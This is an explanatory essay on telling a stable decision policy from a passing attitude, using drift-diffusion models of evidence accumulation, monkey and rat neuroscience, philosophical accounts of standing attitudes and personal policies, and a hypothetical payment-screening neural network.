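# Telling a stable decision policy from a passing attitude in a trained neural network

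## Decision policies, attitudes and trained networks

A decision policy is a setting or rule that governs how a system makes decisions, for example how much evidence it requires before it commits or how much weight it gives to each kind of evidence. An attitude is a stance, such as belief, desire or approval, towards some content. Neuroscientists and philosophers use both notions to explain and judge the choices of people and animals. Both also apply, with some care, to trained neural networks, whose choices often vary from one run to the next.

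Suppose a network that screens payments is asked 100 times whether to release the same payment at once or hold it until a person has checked it. It holds the payment in 80 runs and releases it in 20. The network may have a cautious policy, or it may merely have been inclined to caution in those 80 runs. The difference matters for predicting what it will do next. If the network requires strong evidence before it releases money, it should also be cautious with other payments, other sums and other wordings of the problem, whereas a passing inclination might not carry over to them.

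### Policies and the three doctors

In *The neurobiology of decision-making and responsibility*, the neuroscientist Michael Shadlen and the philosopher Adina Roskies (2012) come to policies through a problem about free will. They start from the fact that brains are noisy. When an experimenter shows an animal the same image several times, a neuron in its visual cortex might fire 10 times on one showing, 6 on the next and 17 on the one after that. Averaging over many neurons helps only up to a point, because the neurons share some of their variability. The rest of the brain cannot separate the noise from the signal, so it makes mistakes. An agent that errs too often can change its policy by slowing down and gathering more evidence before it chooses, even if it knows nothing about neurons.

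Shadlen and Roskies define policies as "high-level heuristics that affect the parameters of decision-making", and add that context can modulate them. Their examples are the relative weight of speed and accuracy, the relative weight of different types of information, and the penalty that an agent assigns to different degrees of expected error. They concentrate on the trade-off between speed and accuracy because neuroscience has made the most progress on it. A higher bound (the level of accumulated evidence at which deliberation stops) makes decisions slower and more accurate. *Neuronal Correlates of Decision Making*, an earlier report by Platt, Dayan and colleagues, including Shadlen, defines policy and strategy more abstractly, as operations that serve the agent's goals by acting on the control factors of a decision, such as its criterion or the utilities that enter it. On either definition,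 a policy concerns how to decide and does not specify what a particular decision is about.

Three imaginary doctors show why this matters when we judge an agent. Doctor A values speed over accuracy and makes a hasty, incorrect diagnosis. Doctor B values accuracy over speed, diagnoses correctly and saves the patient. Doctor C also values accuracy over speed, but fails to act in time to stop his patient's bleeding. B and C have the same policy, yet we judge them differently because C applied it in circumstances that called for haste. If B's patient had died through bad luck, we would have no grounds to blame her. We would therefore misjudge the unlucky B if we looked only at outcomes, and C if we looked only at policies. Similarly, the payment network's owners cannot tell from one released payment that turns out to be fraudulent whether the network had bad settings or bad luck.

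Doctor A might plead that her preference for speed was only the result of noise in her brain. Shadlen and Roskies reject this excuse because medical training should lead to "non-volatile policies", which hold up against noise, emotion, distraction and lack of sleep. They would be more lenient if a drug or a disease had disturbed the mechanism that sets her bound. I think it matters for the network that both the excuse and the reply depend on the idea that a policy should be stable but may not be.

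 Her haste came from a setting of speed against accuracy even if that setting lasted a single night.

In a footnote, Shadlen and Roskies concede that "it is not clear how to distinguish attitudes and policies". They write as if the two were different, but allow that the only difference may be that scientists have begun to explain how brains implement policies and can explain little about attitudes. Their main text blurs the line further. Early on, they count temperament, values and passions as policies. Later they give a single list of "attitudes or policies", which includes beliefs about moral obligations, aversion to risk, and attitudes to one's own group and to outsiders. Aversion to risk is the item closest to the network's caution, but the list doesn't specify whether it is an attitude or a policy.

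The essay gives no support for distinguishing policies from attitudes by how long they last. It describes policies as "malleable, context-dependent, and pervasive", and holds that we can fault agents for failing to revise them. A doctor who puts speed first in the emergency room and accuracy first in the clinic may be following one conditional policy, a stable rule that calls for different behaviour in different contexts. Moral beliefs and attitudes to groups, meanwhile, often last for decades. Philosophers distinguish an occurrent attitude, which is active now, from a standing one, which a person holds even when it is not active. A passing attitude is an occurrent attitude with no underlying standing attitude or policy.

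A setting or a stance can be either lasting or temporary. The network might have held the 80 payments because it always requires a lot of evidence, or because it has a lasting bias against this kind of transfer. Alternatively, a phrase in the problem might have raised the amount of evidence the network required in those runs alone, or the network might have formed an unfavourable view of this payment in each run that had no lasting basis. Evidence against one of these explanations does not by itself establish any of the others.

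### Weights, activations and context

A neural network is a large calculation with adjustable numbers called weights. Training sets the weights, which then stay the same from run to run. The context is everything the network receives in a run, including instructions, the conversation so far, documents and the task. As it processes each context, the network computes many intermediate numbers called activations.

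Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describe how this works in a language model. The model handles text as a series of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. From the weights and the tokens so far, it computes a probability for each possible next token, and the probability of a whole text is the product of these steps:

p(s₁, s₂, s₃, …) = p(s₁) × p(s₂ | s₁) × p(s₃ | s₁, s₂) × …

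The model represents a text internally as a long list of numbers called activations. Liu and colleagues report that this list has 768 numbers in the smallest version of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, and 12,288 in its much larger successor, GPT-3.

Unlike a doctor who stays tired from one patient to the next, a network with fixed weights retains nothing between runs unless someone copies it into the context. If all 100 runs had the same context, then "inclined to caution on those occasions" cannot mean a mood that lasted for 80 runs. Something within each run must explain why the runs differed.

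Sampling is the usual reason a model gives different outputs for the same input. As *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs* (2025) explains, most language models choose each token by a weighted random draw from the computed probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is. At temperature zero the model should always produce the most likely token, so the same input should lead to the same output.

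In practice, a network run at temperature zero does not always give the same output for the same input. In *Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026), exact repeats at temperature zero gave distinct outputs in about 24% of runs for OpenAI's gpt-4o-mini and about 9% for Meta's llama3.1-8b. The outputs shared most of their vocabulary, so many of the differences may be only in wording, which need not change the decision. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) compares token probabilities across different processors and batch sizes (how many requests the hardware handles together). The variation was negligible for tokens with a probability close to 0 or 1 and significant for those between 0.2 and 0.8. If a network gives "hold" a probability of 0.8, it is at the edge of that sensitive range, whereas a probability of 0.99 would barely change on different hardware.

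Researchers can also examine the network's activations. A probe is a small classifier trained to predict a property from activations. For example, researchers might train one on many payment problems to predict whether the network will hold the payment. In steering, researchers change the activations along a chosen direction and measure how behaviour changes, for example whether the network now holds the payment in 95 runs instead of 80. A successful probe shows that the activations contain information about the coming choice. Steering can show that changing the activations alters the choice, which a probe alone cannot.

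### The other meaning of "policy"

Writing about trained networks often uses "policy" in a different sense, which comes from reinforcement learning, a family of methods that train a system by rewarding some of its actions. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) defines a policy as a function that maps each state of the environment to a probability distribution over actions. For a language model, the prompt is the state and the whole response is the action, so the policy gives the probability of every possible response to every possible prompt. Calling this mapping a "policy function" helps distinguish it from a decision policy.

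Lambert's example of a thermostat that learns by trial and error illustrates the difference. The thermostat earns a reward whenever the room is within two degrees of 70°F. One policy function it might learn turns the heater on with probability 1 below 70°F and with probability 0 otherwise. Before training, the thermostat switches the heater on and off regardless of the temperature. It still has a policy function, since at every temperature there is some probability that it turns the heater on, but it has no threshold. The 70°F threshold corresponds to a decision policy. It is a single setting that explains what the device does across a range of temperatures, and someone could move it to 65°F without changing the rest of the rule.

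Every output of a network comes from its policy function, including the 80 held payments, the 20 released ones, and any response it gives only once in a million runs. The reinforcement-learning sense of "policy" therefore cannot distinguish a cautious policy from a passing inclination. Fixed weights keep the policy function stable, but it may still give very different probabilities for two prompts that differ only in some irrelevant detail. The network has a decision policy if some setting explains its choices across many contexts, as the threshold explains the thermostat's.

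### Two ways to get 80 out of 100

Platt and colleagues describe two mechanisms that could make an agent's choices vary under identical conditions. In the first, the agent applies a fixed rule to a noisy evaluation. Suppose the network holds the payment whenever the balance of reasons for holding is above zero, and this balance varies from run to run along a bell curve. If the average is 0.84 standard deviations above zero, the network will hold the payment in 80% of runs. In the second mechanism, the evaluation is the same every time, and the agent chooses at random, with an 80% chance of holding. Both mechanisms produce the same frequency of choices, and Platt and colleagues conclude that the two cannot be distinguished by behaviour. But they differ in whether the network's assessment changes between runs, which is the point at issue. If the network releases the payment in 20 of 100 runs,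 a noisy evaluation means that its assessment favoured release in those 20, whereas random choice means that its assessment was the same in all 100.

Noisy evaluation has strong support for simple perceptual decisions in animals, because recordings link errors to variable neural activity. A language model has the coin by design, since sampling is a weighted random draw, but its evaluation could also be noisy. *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025), a philosophical paper, points out that each token a model draws constrains the ones after it, so at any temperature above zero a model can give inconsistent answers to the same question. If the payment network writes out its reasoning before it decides, a chance word near the start could steer the reasoning towards or away from caution. When it reaches the decision, the probability of "hold" might be close to 1 in some runs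 and close to 0 in others.

Shadlen and Roskies are more hopeful about what behaviour can reveal. They think observers can infer a setting, such as the height of the bound, from what an agent does. Observers can also ask the agent, though its answer may be wrong. The two positions are compatible because the inference uses much more than one frequency. In the experiments supporting this inference, researchers varied the difficulty of the decision and recorded how often the subject was right and how long it took. The count of 80 holds comes from one problem, repeated at one level of difficulty, with no record of how long each decision took.

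## Accumulation to a bound: a decision policy expressed as a number

The random-dot motion task provides the measurements missing from the count of 80 holds. A monkey or a person watches a patch of flickering dots and judges whether they are moving left or right overall. Each dot appears briefly and reappears 40 milliseconds later, either at a random place or shifted in the true direction of motion. The probability of a shift is the motion strength. At 0% the dots move randomly, and at 100% they all move in the same direction.

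In the free-response version, the observer answers when it is ready by looking at a target on the left or the right. The experimenter therefore records a choice and a reaction time on every trial. Strong and weak motion come in random order, so the observer cannot adjust its caution to suit the difficulty of the next trial.

### Summing evidence to a bound

The drift-diffusion model is the usual explanation of behaviour in this task. Suppose the dots are moving right. At each instant the observer receives a sample of evidence, positive if it favours right and negative if it favours left. Over one second the samples add up to v on average, with noise of standard deviation s. The observer keeps a running total, the decision variable, which starts at zero and tends to rise, with many reversals. The observer chooses right if the total reaches +A first, and left, which is an error, if it reaches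 −A first. The reaction time is the time the total takes to reach +A or −A, plus the time for seeing the dots and moving the eyes.

Two formulas follow:

accuracy = 1 / (1 + exp(−2vA/s²))

mean decision time = (A/v) × tanh(vA/s²)

Here tanh is a function that climbs from 0 towards 1 as the quantity in brackets grows. With s = 1, three cases show how the formulas behave:

| Strength of evidence (v) | Bound (A) | Correct choices | Mean decision time |
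|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 88.1% | 0.76 s |
| 1 | 1.5 | 95.3% | 1.36 s |
| 0.5 | 1 | 73.1% | 0.92 s |

Raising the bound from 1 to 1.5 cuts errors by more than half and adds 0.6 seconds to each decision. Halving the evidence also slows the observer down but makes it less accurate, so slowness alone doesn't show that an observer is cautious.

With s fixed at 1, anyone who has measured the proportion of correct choices, p, and the mean decision time, T, can work backwards to the bound and the evidence:

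vA = ½ ln(p / (1 − p))

A/v = T / (2p − 1)

The payment network's 80 holds out of 100 determine only the product vA, which is 0.69. A bound of 1 with evidence of strength 0.69 would fit, as would a bound of 0.5 with evidence twice as strong. Nobody should assume that the network accumulates evidence this way, but if it did, its average decision time would distinguish the two cases. It would be 0.87 seconds with the higher bound and 0.22 seconds with the lower.

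The units of evidence are arbitrary, so, as the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science explains in its entry on the model, researchers must fix the drift, the noise or the bound before they can estimate the other two. For example, the cautious observer in the table, with v = 1 and A = 1.5, would behave exactly like an observer with a bound of 1 whose evidence has two-thirds of the strength and two-thirds of the noise. Researchers can therefore infer from behaviour how much evidence an observer requires relative to the noise, but not whether the observer has raised its bound or scaled down the evidence.

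The simplest version of the model also wrongly predicts that errors take as long as correct choices, when errors are typically slower. In 1978 the psychologist Roger Ratcliff fixed this by letting the drift vary from trial to trial. The starting point and the bound can vary too. A fitted bound is therefore an estimate over many trials, and does not show that the bound was the same on each of them, let alone that it will be the same in a few months.

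### The bound, the leaning and the evidence

In the model, the bound is the decision policy. It is in place before the dots appear and applies whichever way they move. The drift and the noise describe the evidence. The decision variable halfway through a trial is a momentary leaning. At +0.5, the observer favours right but has not chosen it, and this leaning ends with the trial.

A short calculation shows how the policy and the leaning come apart. If the decision variable has reached x, the chance that it will go on to reach the correct bound first is

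[1 − exp(−2v(A + x)/s²)] / [1 − exp(−4vA/s²)]

Suppose v = s = 1 and noise has carried the total to −0.5, so the observer leans towards the wrong answer. It will still choose correctly 64% of the time with a bound of 1 and 87% of the time with a bound of 1.5. The leaning and the quality of the evidence still to come are the same in both cases, so the difference is due entirely to the policy. A researcher who measured only the leaning at that moment would find no difference between the two observers.

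*Decision-Making and Consciousness*, a chapter in a neuroscience textbook, gives the example of a threshold for reading mammograms. A low threshold catches nearly all cancers but alarms many healthy women. This may be sensible if the next step is a harmless test, but it is harder to justify if it is a risky procedure. According to the chapter, a threshold reflects both what the decision-maker knows and their attitude to the benefits of being right and the harms of being wrong.

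Even when a policy is a single number, an attitude may help explain its value. The policy and the attitude are still different. For example, two radiologists could care equally about missed cancers but set different thresholds because the disease is more common among one radiologist's patients.

### Evidence in MT, accumulation in LIP

Neurons in the middle temporal area (MT) of a monkey's visual cortex respond to motion, and each fires faster for one direction than for its opposite. As one would expect of momentary evidence, their firing follows the display from moment to moment and does not build up over a trial.

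The neuroscientist William Newsome and his colleagues tested whether monkeys use this activity. While a monkey watched the dots, they passed a weak current through a cluster of a few hundred MT neurons that preferred the same direction. The monkey then chose that direction more often, mainly when the motion was weak. *Decision-Making and Consciousness* points out that if Newsome had tested only strong motion, the current would have had no visible effect, and he might have concluded that MT plays no part in the decision.

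The running total appears in another region, the lateral intraparietal area (LIP), which links vision with plans to move the eyes. When one of the two targets lies in the part of space an LIP neuron responds to, the neuron's average firing rate rises as evidence for that target accumulates, and it rises faster when the motion is stronger. Shadlen and Roskies report that the firing rate reached the same level about 70 milliseconds before the eyes moved to that target, regardless of the strength of the evidence or the speed of the decision. They interpret this common level as the bound. They suggest the rule might be to choose right once the MT neurons that respond most to rightward motion have each fired about six more spikes than those that respond most to leftward motion.

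### Ramps or steps

If a neuron jumped from a low rate to a high one at a different moment on each trial, its average across trials would still climb smoothly, so a smooth average does not show that activity climbs smoothly on any single trial. Gradual accumulation passes through states in which the animal favours right slightly, then more strongly, but if all the relevant neurons jumped together, nothing in their activity would correspond to a slight leaning. Huk and Meister (2012) argued more generally, in *Neural correlates and neural computations in posterior parietal cortex during perceptual decision-making*, that the match between LIP activity and decisions left open what LIP computes.

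Steinemann, Stine and colleagues (2024), in *Direct observation of the neural computations underlying a single decision*, recorded up to 203 LIP neurons at once, enough to follow a single decision over time. On single trials, the combined signal wandered up and down instead of rising steadily. The spread between trials grew with time, and the correlations between earlier and later moments closely matched those of a diffusion process. The signal also predicted the animal's choice and reaction time. This is good evidence for gradual accumulation in the population, although individual neurons could still behave differently.

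Luo, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Transitions in dynamical regime and neural mode during perceptual decisions*, recorded from the frontal cortex and the striatum, a structure beneath the cortex, while rats judged whether they had heard more clicks from the left or the right. Some neurons ramped, some stepped, and others fell in between. A single model with one accumulating decision variable captured all of these responses. Each neuron responds to that variable with separate weights before and after the animal commits to a choice. A neuron ramps if its two weights are equal and steps if it responds mainly after commitment. Ramps and steps are therefore compatible with the same gradual process, at least in these regions of the rat brain.

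### What sets the bound

In 2012 Shadlen and Roskies wrote that nobody yet knew how the brain sets the bound or detects that the total has reached it. They thought the basal ganglia, a group of structures deep in the brain, were the most likely candidates. Later experiments have partly answered this question.

Hanks, Kiani and Shadlen (2014), in *A neural mechanism of speed-accuracy tradeoff in macaque area LIP*, trained two monkeys to favour speed in some sessions and accuracy in others. In the speed regime, a correct choice earned an immediate reward. In the accuracy regime, no reward came until 600 to 800 milliseconds after the dots appeared, so the monkeys had little to gain by hurrying. Hanks and colleagues fitted the drift-diffusion model to the choices and reaction times and found that the monkeys required 43% less evidence in the speed regime. Sensitivity to motion went up in one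 monkey and down in the other, so a change in the quality of the evidence does not explain the result. Pressure for speed may change that quality in other cases, since Standage, Blohm and Dorris (2014), in *On the neural implementation of the speed-accuracy trade-off*, review research suggesting that the trade-off can involve changes in how the brain encodes evidence.

LIP neurons reached the same final firing rate whether or not the monkey was in a hurry, although one would expect a lower rate when it was. In the speed regime, however, the neurons received more of a signal called urgency, which grows with time and does not depend on the direction or strength of the motion. This extra activity brought them closer to the threshold, so they needed less evidence to reach it. Hanks and colleagues then put the measured urgency signals into the model and let nothing else differ between the regimes.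 The model accounted for 99% of the variation in one monkey's behaviour and 97% in the other's.

The decision can be pictured as a race between two totals, one for left and one for right, towards the same upper bound. Adding an equal amount to both totals produces the same behaviour as lowering the bound, but through a different mechanism. The policy is the amount of evidence needed to get from the start to the bound. The brain changed that amount while the bound stayed fixed, so a researcher who looked for the policy only in the firing rate at which the monkey commits would have concluded that it never changed.

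Other recordings, from single neurons in monkeys trading speed against accuracy, have been harder to match to accumulation models and had led some researchers to add new mechanisms to them. Cassey, Heathcote and Brown (2014), in *Brain and Behavior in Decision-Making*, showed that existing models could account for both the neural activity and the behaviour. They left open exactly which neural activity corresponds to which part of the model.

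The superior colliculus, a midbrain structure that helps generate eye movements, seems to detect when LIP activity is high enough. Stine, Trautmann and colleagues (2023), in *A neural mechanism for terminating decisions*, recorded from both areas simultaneously. LIP activity drifted, whereas the colliculus fired in bursts, and a large burst normally ended the decision. When the researchers used a drug to silence some neurons in the colliculus on one side, the monkeys chose the target on the opposite side less often and took longer when they did choose it. Their choices also became more sensitive to the motion.

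A higher bound for that one choice would explain all three effects. In the fitted model, this bound rose by 31.9%, compared with 6.6% after a saline injection, but the model also needed a bias in the evidence to explain the choices fully. LIP activity just before the choice was about 28% higher than without the drug. Experiments that inactivated LIP itself had not produced these signs of a raised bound.

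The drugged monkeys needed more evidence because the mechanism that ends decisions had become less sensitive, so it would be odd to say that they had adopted a more cautious policy. Shadlen and Roskies would similarly be lenient with a doctor whose haste was caused by a drug or disease. An agent can thus behave as if its bound has risen when nothing has adjusted its policy to suit its goals.

The experiment also does not identify what adjusts the policy. Hanks and colleagues do not know where the urgency signal originates. Stine and colleagues speculate that part of the basal ganglia inhibits the colliculus until LIP activity is high. That would help explain how the brain applies a threshold, but not how it sets the amount of evidence required.

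### When a leaning becomes a commitment

In the free-response task, the eye movement marks the end of the decision. Luo and colleagues' rats had to keep still until a fixed time, so they could decide well before they moved. The researchers estimated when the rats decided from the activity of many neurons. Early in a trial, the clicks largely drove that activity. Later, it became mostly insensitive to the clicks and began to change in a new direction under its own dynamics.

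If this transition was the moment of commitment, later clicks should not have affected the choice. Luo and colleagues found that clicks before the estimated moment influenced which way the rat turned, and that the influence of later clicks fell abruptly to zero. The moment varied widely and sometimes came a second or more before the movement, but they could identify it in only about 35% of trials.

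This result gives a practical way to tell a leaning from a commitment. New evidence can still overturn a leaning, but it has no effect after commitment. An observer who only decoded the animal's preference could confuse the two, because both may favour the same side.

Zylberberg and Shadlen (2026), in *Behavioral demands organize a decision process into distinct yet coordinated neural representations*, separated the end of a decision from its content. Their monkeys first looked at a neutral target to indicate that they had decided, which switched off the dots. They later looked at another target to indicate the direction. In recordings of 3,566 LIP neurons over 31 sessions, largely separate groups of neurons carried these two kinds of information.

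The monkeys' behaviour suggests that a single process determined both when they stopped and what they chose. One drift-diffusion model explained both reports, and a model in which stopping time was unrelated to the evidence fitted much less well. Fluctuations in the neural activity that represented the choice also predicted later fluctuations in the activity that represented stopping. Finding separate neural signals for caution and preference would therefore not show that they come from separate mechanisms.

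### Four hard cases

The basic model assumes that the bound is constant, the starting point is unbiased and the choice is final. Actual decisions often depart from these assumptions, and it is not always obvious whether a departure is a change of policy.

The model that So and colleagues fitted keeps the bound constant up to a certain moment and then lowers it at an accelerating rate. A total of 0.8 might be too little evidence after 0.3 seconds and enough after two. The observer follows the same rule at both times, and that rule sets how much evidence to require at each moment. The rule makes sense if waiting has a downside. This policy is a curve instead of a single number, and it changes only if the whole curve does, as it did between the two regimes in the experiment by Hanks and colleagues. Researchers still dispute how often bounds fall in this way.

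**A bound raised after an error.** Imagine an observer that uses a bound of 1 after a correct choice and 1.5 after a mistake. If it always returns to 1 after its next correct choice, it has a single policy that depends on the last result. If the bound stays at 1.5 whatever happens next, the mistake has changed the policy. The first decision after the error uses the same bound in both cases, so telling them apart requires examining later decisions. Pooling all the trials would hide the conditional rule. With v = s = 1, the conditional observer would use the higher bound on about 11% of trials, and its overall accuracy would match that of a constant bound of 1.04, which it never uses.

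After Hanks and colleagues removed the delay that had rewarded patience, both of their monkeys kept the changed setting and continued to make slower, more accurate decisions for several daily sessions. One gradually sped up over 15 sessions after the experimenters also removed a time penalty for errors. The other sped up only after the experimenters began to cut the display short on half the trials. This looks like a new policy that lasted after the reason for it was gone, but the monkeys may instead have kept a conditional policy, "take your time when haste gains nothing", and applied it to an outdated expectation about the reward. A monkey that always waits will not discover that quick answers now bring the reward sooner.

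Researchers often use the starting point to represent a tendency to repeat past actions, and Luo and colleagues found that biases from previous trials led rats to begin preparing a movement before the clicks started. Suppose the last trial moves the starting point to +0.3, with v = s = 1 and bounds of ±1. The observer will be correct 94% of the time if the dots move right, but only 77% of the time if they move left. The starting point is a leaning the observer has before it sees any evidence, but the rule that sets it, perhaps "start towards the side that was last rewarded", can be a stable policy.

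On a single trial, though, this leaning and an unequal policy produce the same behaviour, because starting at +0.3 with bounds of ±1 is equivalent to starting at zero with bounds of +0.7 and −1.3. The difference appears over a series of trials. A bias that switches sides with the previous result comes from one rule applied to new circumstances, whereas a bias that always favours right may be a lasting difference in how much evidence the observer requires for each side.

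If the total moves from +0.5 to −0.5 before it reaches a bound, the observer's leaning has reversed, but it has not revised a decision, because it had not yet made one. A person may also choose right, start to move and then switch to left. Shadlen and Roskies treat this switch as a second decision process, whereas So and colleagues suggest that the original process is still running, so evidence that arrived too late for the first choice can reverse it before the movement is complete. Their suggestion is hard to square with the rat results, in which clicks after commitment did not affect the choice, but an early movement may not mark the same kind of commitment in people.

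On either account, new evidence can reverse the choice without changing the policy. The observer may also have a policy for changing its choice, which sets how much contrary evidence it requires before it switches. That policy would have changed if the observer began to switch on weaker contrary evidence in otherwise identical circumstances.

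## Occurrent attitudes, standing attitudes and personal policies

The drift-diffusion model represents a policy as the bound and a leaning as the decision variable. Nobody has a comparable model for most of what people believe, want and resolve to do. Philosophers instead ask how long a state lasts, how many situations it covers, and what would lead the person to give it up.

### Beliefs during sleep

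In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2025) distinguishes standing attitudes from occurrent ones. His belief that Paris is the capital of France is a standing attitude, because he has it even when he is asleep, while his active thought that France has won more medals than Australia is an occurrent one. He suggests calling the active state a judgment and keeping "belief" for the lasting one. He draws the same distinction for desires and for neural networks, where he places occurrent attitudes in the activations and standing ones in the weights.

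The same attitude can be standing at one time and occurrent at another. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* entry, Harry believes plaid ties are hideous, but the thought rarely crosses his mind. When it does, his belief is briefly occurrent. Someone who observed only that moment could not tell whether Harry had disliked plaid for 20 years or had a sudden, passing dislike of the tie in front of him.

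Asking Harry what he thinks may not settle the matter, because people can answer questions they have never considered. Robert Audi's paper *Dispositional Beliefs and Dispositions to Believe* (1994) distinguishes a belief someone already has from a readiness to form one. In an example from the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, you have presumably never wondered whether Ronald McDonald was president of the United States, but you would agree at once that he was not. Some philosophers call this a tacit belief. If beliefs are stored representations, your answer comes from other things you have stored and was not itself stored before someone asked.

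You would answer just as quickly and confidently about Ronald McDonald as about Paris, so speed and confidence don't prove a standing belief. What people do without being asked is better evidence. In another example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Kai reads that some astronomers no longer count Pluto as a planet, then forgets about it for several days. When his son's textbook lists nine planets, he remembers the news about Pluto without being asked and objects. This test isn't perfect either, since a false sentence in a textbook can also prompt a reader to work out an objection for the first time.

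### A policy of one glass of wine

People also adopt standing rules on purpose. The philosopher Michael Bratman (2005), in *Personal Rules and Rational Willpower*, describes a diner who enjoys wine but likes to work after dinner. She prefers regularly having one glass to regularly having two, because a second glass spoils her work. But during dinner she briefly prefers two glasses, just this once. She knows this will keep happening, so she considers a policy of having only one.

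For Bratman, a personal policy is a general intention that settles a recurring situation in advance, so a diner with a policy on wine need not weigh wine against work every evening. The grammar of "intend" can distinguish general intentions from particular ones. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that "I intend to walk home" can be about this evening, whereas "I intend that I walk home" can only describe a general practice.

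A diner's policy about wine would be useless if she reconsidered it whenever someone offered her a glass. In *Planning and the Stability of Intention*, Bratman describes the stability of an intention as its rational resistance to reconsideration. People have limited time and attention, and they need to coordinate with one another and with their own future plans, so it makes sense to leave most of their intentions alone. They often do this out of habit, without deliberating.

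Sometimes the diner reconsiders. Bratman thinks her policy still has the benefit of the doubt, because the burden of proof is on any challenge to it. He doesn't count the policy as a further reason against the second glass. If it were one, she could create reasons for doing something simply by deciding to do it.

A clear preference for something else is normally enough to defeat this presumption, and Bratman calls sticking to a policy regardless "policy worship". The second glass is therefore a puzzle, since the diner clearly prefers it at the time. Bratman's solution is that she knows she would later regret the second glass and be glad to have refused it, and this knowledge undermines her present preference. At her daughter's wedding, she might still be glad the next morning that she drank an extra glass for a toast. In that case, she can make an exception without giving up the policy.

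Richard Holton, another philosopher who works on temptation, uses the term "resolution" for an intention formed to withstand a later desire. A resolution is only needed where a standing policy and an occurrent desire are likely to conflict. If the diner keeps hers, an observer who knew only what she wanted at that moment would predict her choice wrongly. If she drinks the second glass, she may have abandoned her policy, or she may still hold it but have failed to follow it. What she does on later evenings is better evidence of whether she still holds the policy than that one drink.

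The one-glass policy specifies what the diner should do, unlike the bound in the random-dot task. Valuing, as Bratman describes it, is more like a bound. He says that, in the basic case, to value something is to have a policy of treating it as a justifying consideration when deciding how to act. A person who values punctuality gives lateness a certain weight across many decisions, and Shadlen and Roskies include such weights among their examples of policies.

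But valuing is also an attitude, and Chalmers counts intentions as attitudes too. On these accounts, someone who has a personal policy has an attitude, which may be one reason Shadlen and Roskies found policies and attitudes hard to separate. It is more useful to distinguish governing a whole class of decisions from taking a stance on particular content, such as plaid ties.

### Four reasons to refuse a loan

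Suppose a bank manager turns down a loan for a new restaurant. The contrast between policy and attitude and the contrast between lasting and temporary states give four possible explanations:

| | Standing | For the occasion |
|---|---|---|
| Policy | She never lends to a business without two years of accounts. | After a fraud warning, she asks every applicant for extra proof until Friday. |
| Attitude | She has believed for years that restaurants rarely repay their loans. | The applicant arrives late, and for an hour she thinks his plan is careless. |

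Asking whether she has a policy or a passing attitude compares only the top left of the table with the bottom right. Those explanations differ in both kind and duration, and the question leaves out the other two. If she keeps refusing restaurants for a year, her annoyance with one applicant can't be the reason, but she may simply distrust restaurants rather than have a policy about accounts. If her refusals stop the next Monday, she probably had no standing policy, but she may well have had a temporary one.

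An observer can learn how long the manager's state lasts by watching her over time, but has to change the application to learn whether it is a policy or an attitude. Under the rule about accounts, she would also refuse a hairdresser without accounts, but her distrust of restaurants gives her no reason to refuse him. Her annoyance is harder to classify. If it makes her demand more proof from every applicant that afternoon, it affects her decisions exactly as a temporary policy would, although she never adopted one.

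The diner's preference for a second glass "just this once" is also hard to classify. Bratman describes it as a singular commitment to give the second glass more weight in her present reasoning, and he doesn't count it as a policy because it isn't general. It sets a weight, as a policy might, but favours one particular glass of wine, as an attitude would. The manager's rule, which applies until Friday, is a clearer case of a temporary policy because it covers many applicants.

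Resistance to reconsideration is not a reliable mark of a policy either. In *Updating our selves*, Niker, Reiner and Felsen (2015) discuss a case from Blöser and colleagues about Pat, a 70-year-old grandfather who is convinced that children can flourish only if their parents are married. Pat does not reconsider, even though his son's children are flourishing and their parents are unmarried. His standing attitude resists reconsideration at least as much as the diner's policy does, but the diner has a good reason not to reconsider some questions, while Pat is ignoring evidence that bears directly on his belief.

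### Answers composed on the spot

Surveys often ask people about matters they have never thought about. Suppose one asks whether a town should charge drivers to cross its bridge. A resident who has opposed the charge for years says no. Another has never considered it, but she thinks of her sister, who drives across every day, and also says no. Only the first resident is reporting a standing attitude.

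The second resident may not even have had a settled readiness to form this belief. If the traffic jams had come to mind before her sister did, she might have said yes. She might also remember saying no and go on opposing the charge after the interview, in which case the survey would have created the attitude it was meant to measure.

Asking her again a few times proves little. Suppose she forgets her earlier answers, and each time she is equally likely to think first of her sister or of the traffic. She will then give the same answer in two interviews half of the time, and in all four of four interviews one time in eight. If she nearly always thinks first of her sister, she will nearly always say no, even though she has no view about the charge between interviews.

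In that case, the weight she gives to her family's costs when she makes up her mind is stable. This weighting is much closer to a decision policy than to a belief about bridges. It should also affect her answers about parking fees and bus fares, if her sister would have to pay them. A standing policy can therefore produce a passing attitude, and evidence that she made up her answer on the spot is not evidence that she lacks a policy. The same could be true of the payment network, which starts afresh in every run.

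### Sincere words and contrary habits

In *Acting Contrary to Our Professed Beliefs*, Schwitzgebel uses the case of Juliet to ask what we should say a person believes when her reactions conflict with her stated views. Juliet is a white philosophy professor who has studied the evidence and argues, sincerely and often, that all races are equally intelligent. But in her unguarded reactions, Black students never look bright to her on the first day of term, and an insightful comment surprises her more if a Black student makes it. When she is hiring, she needs more evidence to be convinced that a Black applicant is intelligent than that a white one is.

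Schwitzgebel extends several philosophers' views about other cases to Juliet. Aaron Zimmerman and Tamar Gendler tie belief to thoughtful, evidence-sensitive responses, so on their view Juliet believes that the races are equal. Gendler calls the state behind automatic reactions like hers an "alief". David Hunter's view implies that Juliet believes the opposite of what she professes. Darrell Rowbottom's view implies that she switches between the two beliefs, and Brie Gertler's implies that she has both at once.

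He thinks it is not quite right to say either that she has the belief or that she lacks it. He compares her to his computer, which is almost always stable but tends to crash after a print job. Whether it is stable has no good general answer, but he can say when it is likely to crash. Similarly, someone predicting which side Juliet will take in a debate can say that she believes in equality, while a Black student warning another about her class can fairly say that she doesn't.

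Zimmerman argues that when someone is merely absent-minded, it would be odd to criticise them as ignorant or try to change their mind by argument, as we might if they had a false belief. Schwitzgebel agrees that some of these responses are out of place but thinks others are appropriate. We can criticise Juliet for biased assumptions, and a well-timed argument might interrupt one of her reactions. Similarly, she deserves praise for her judgment of the research but not for deep egalitarian convictions.

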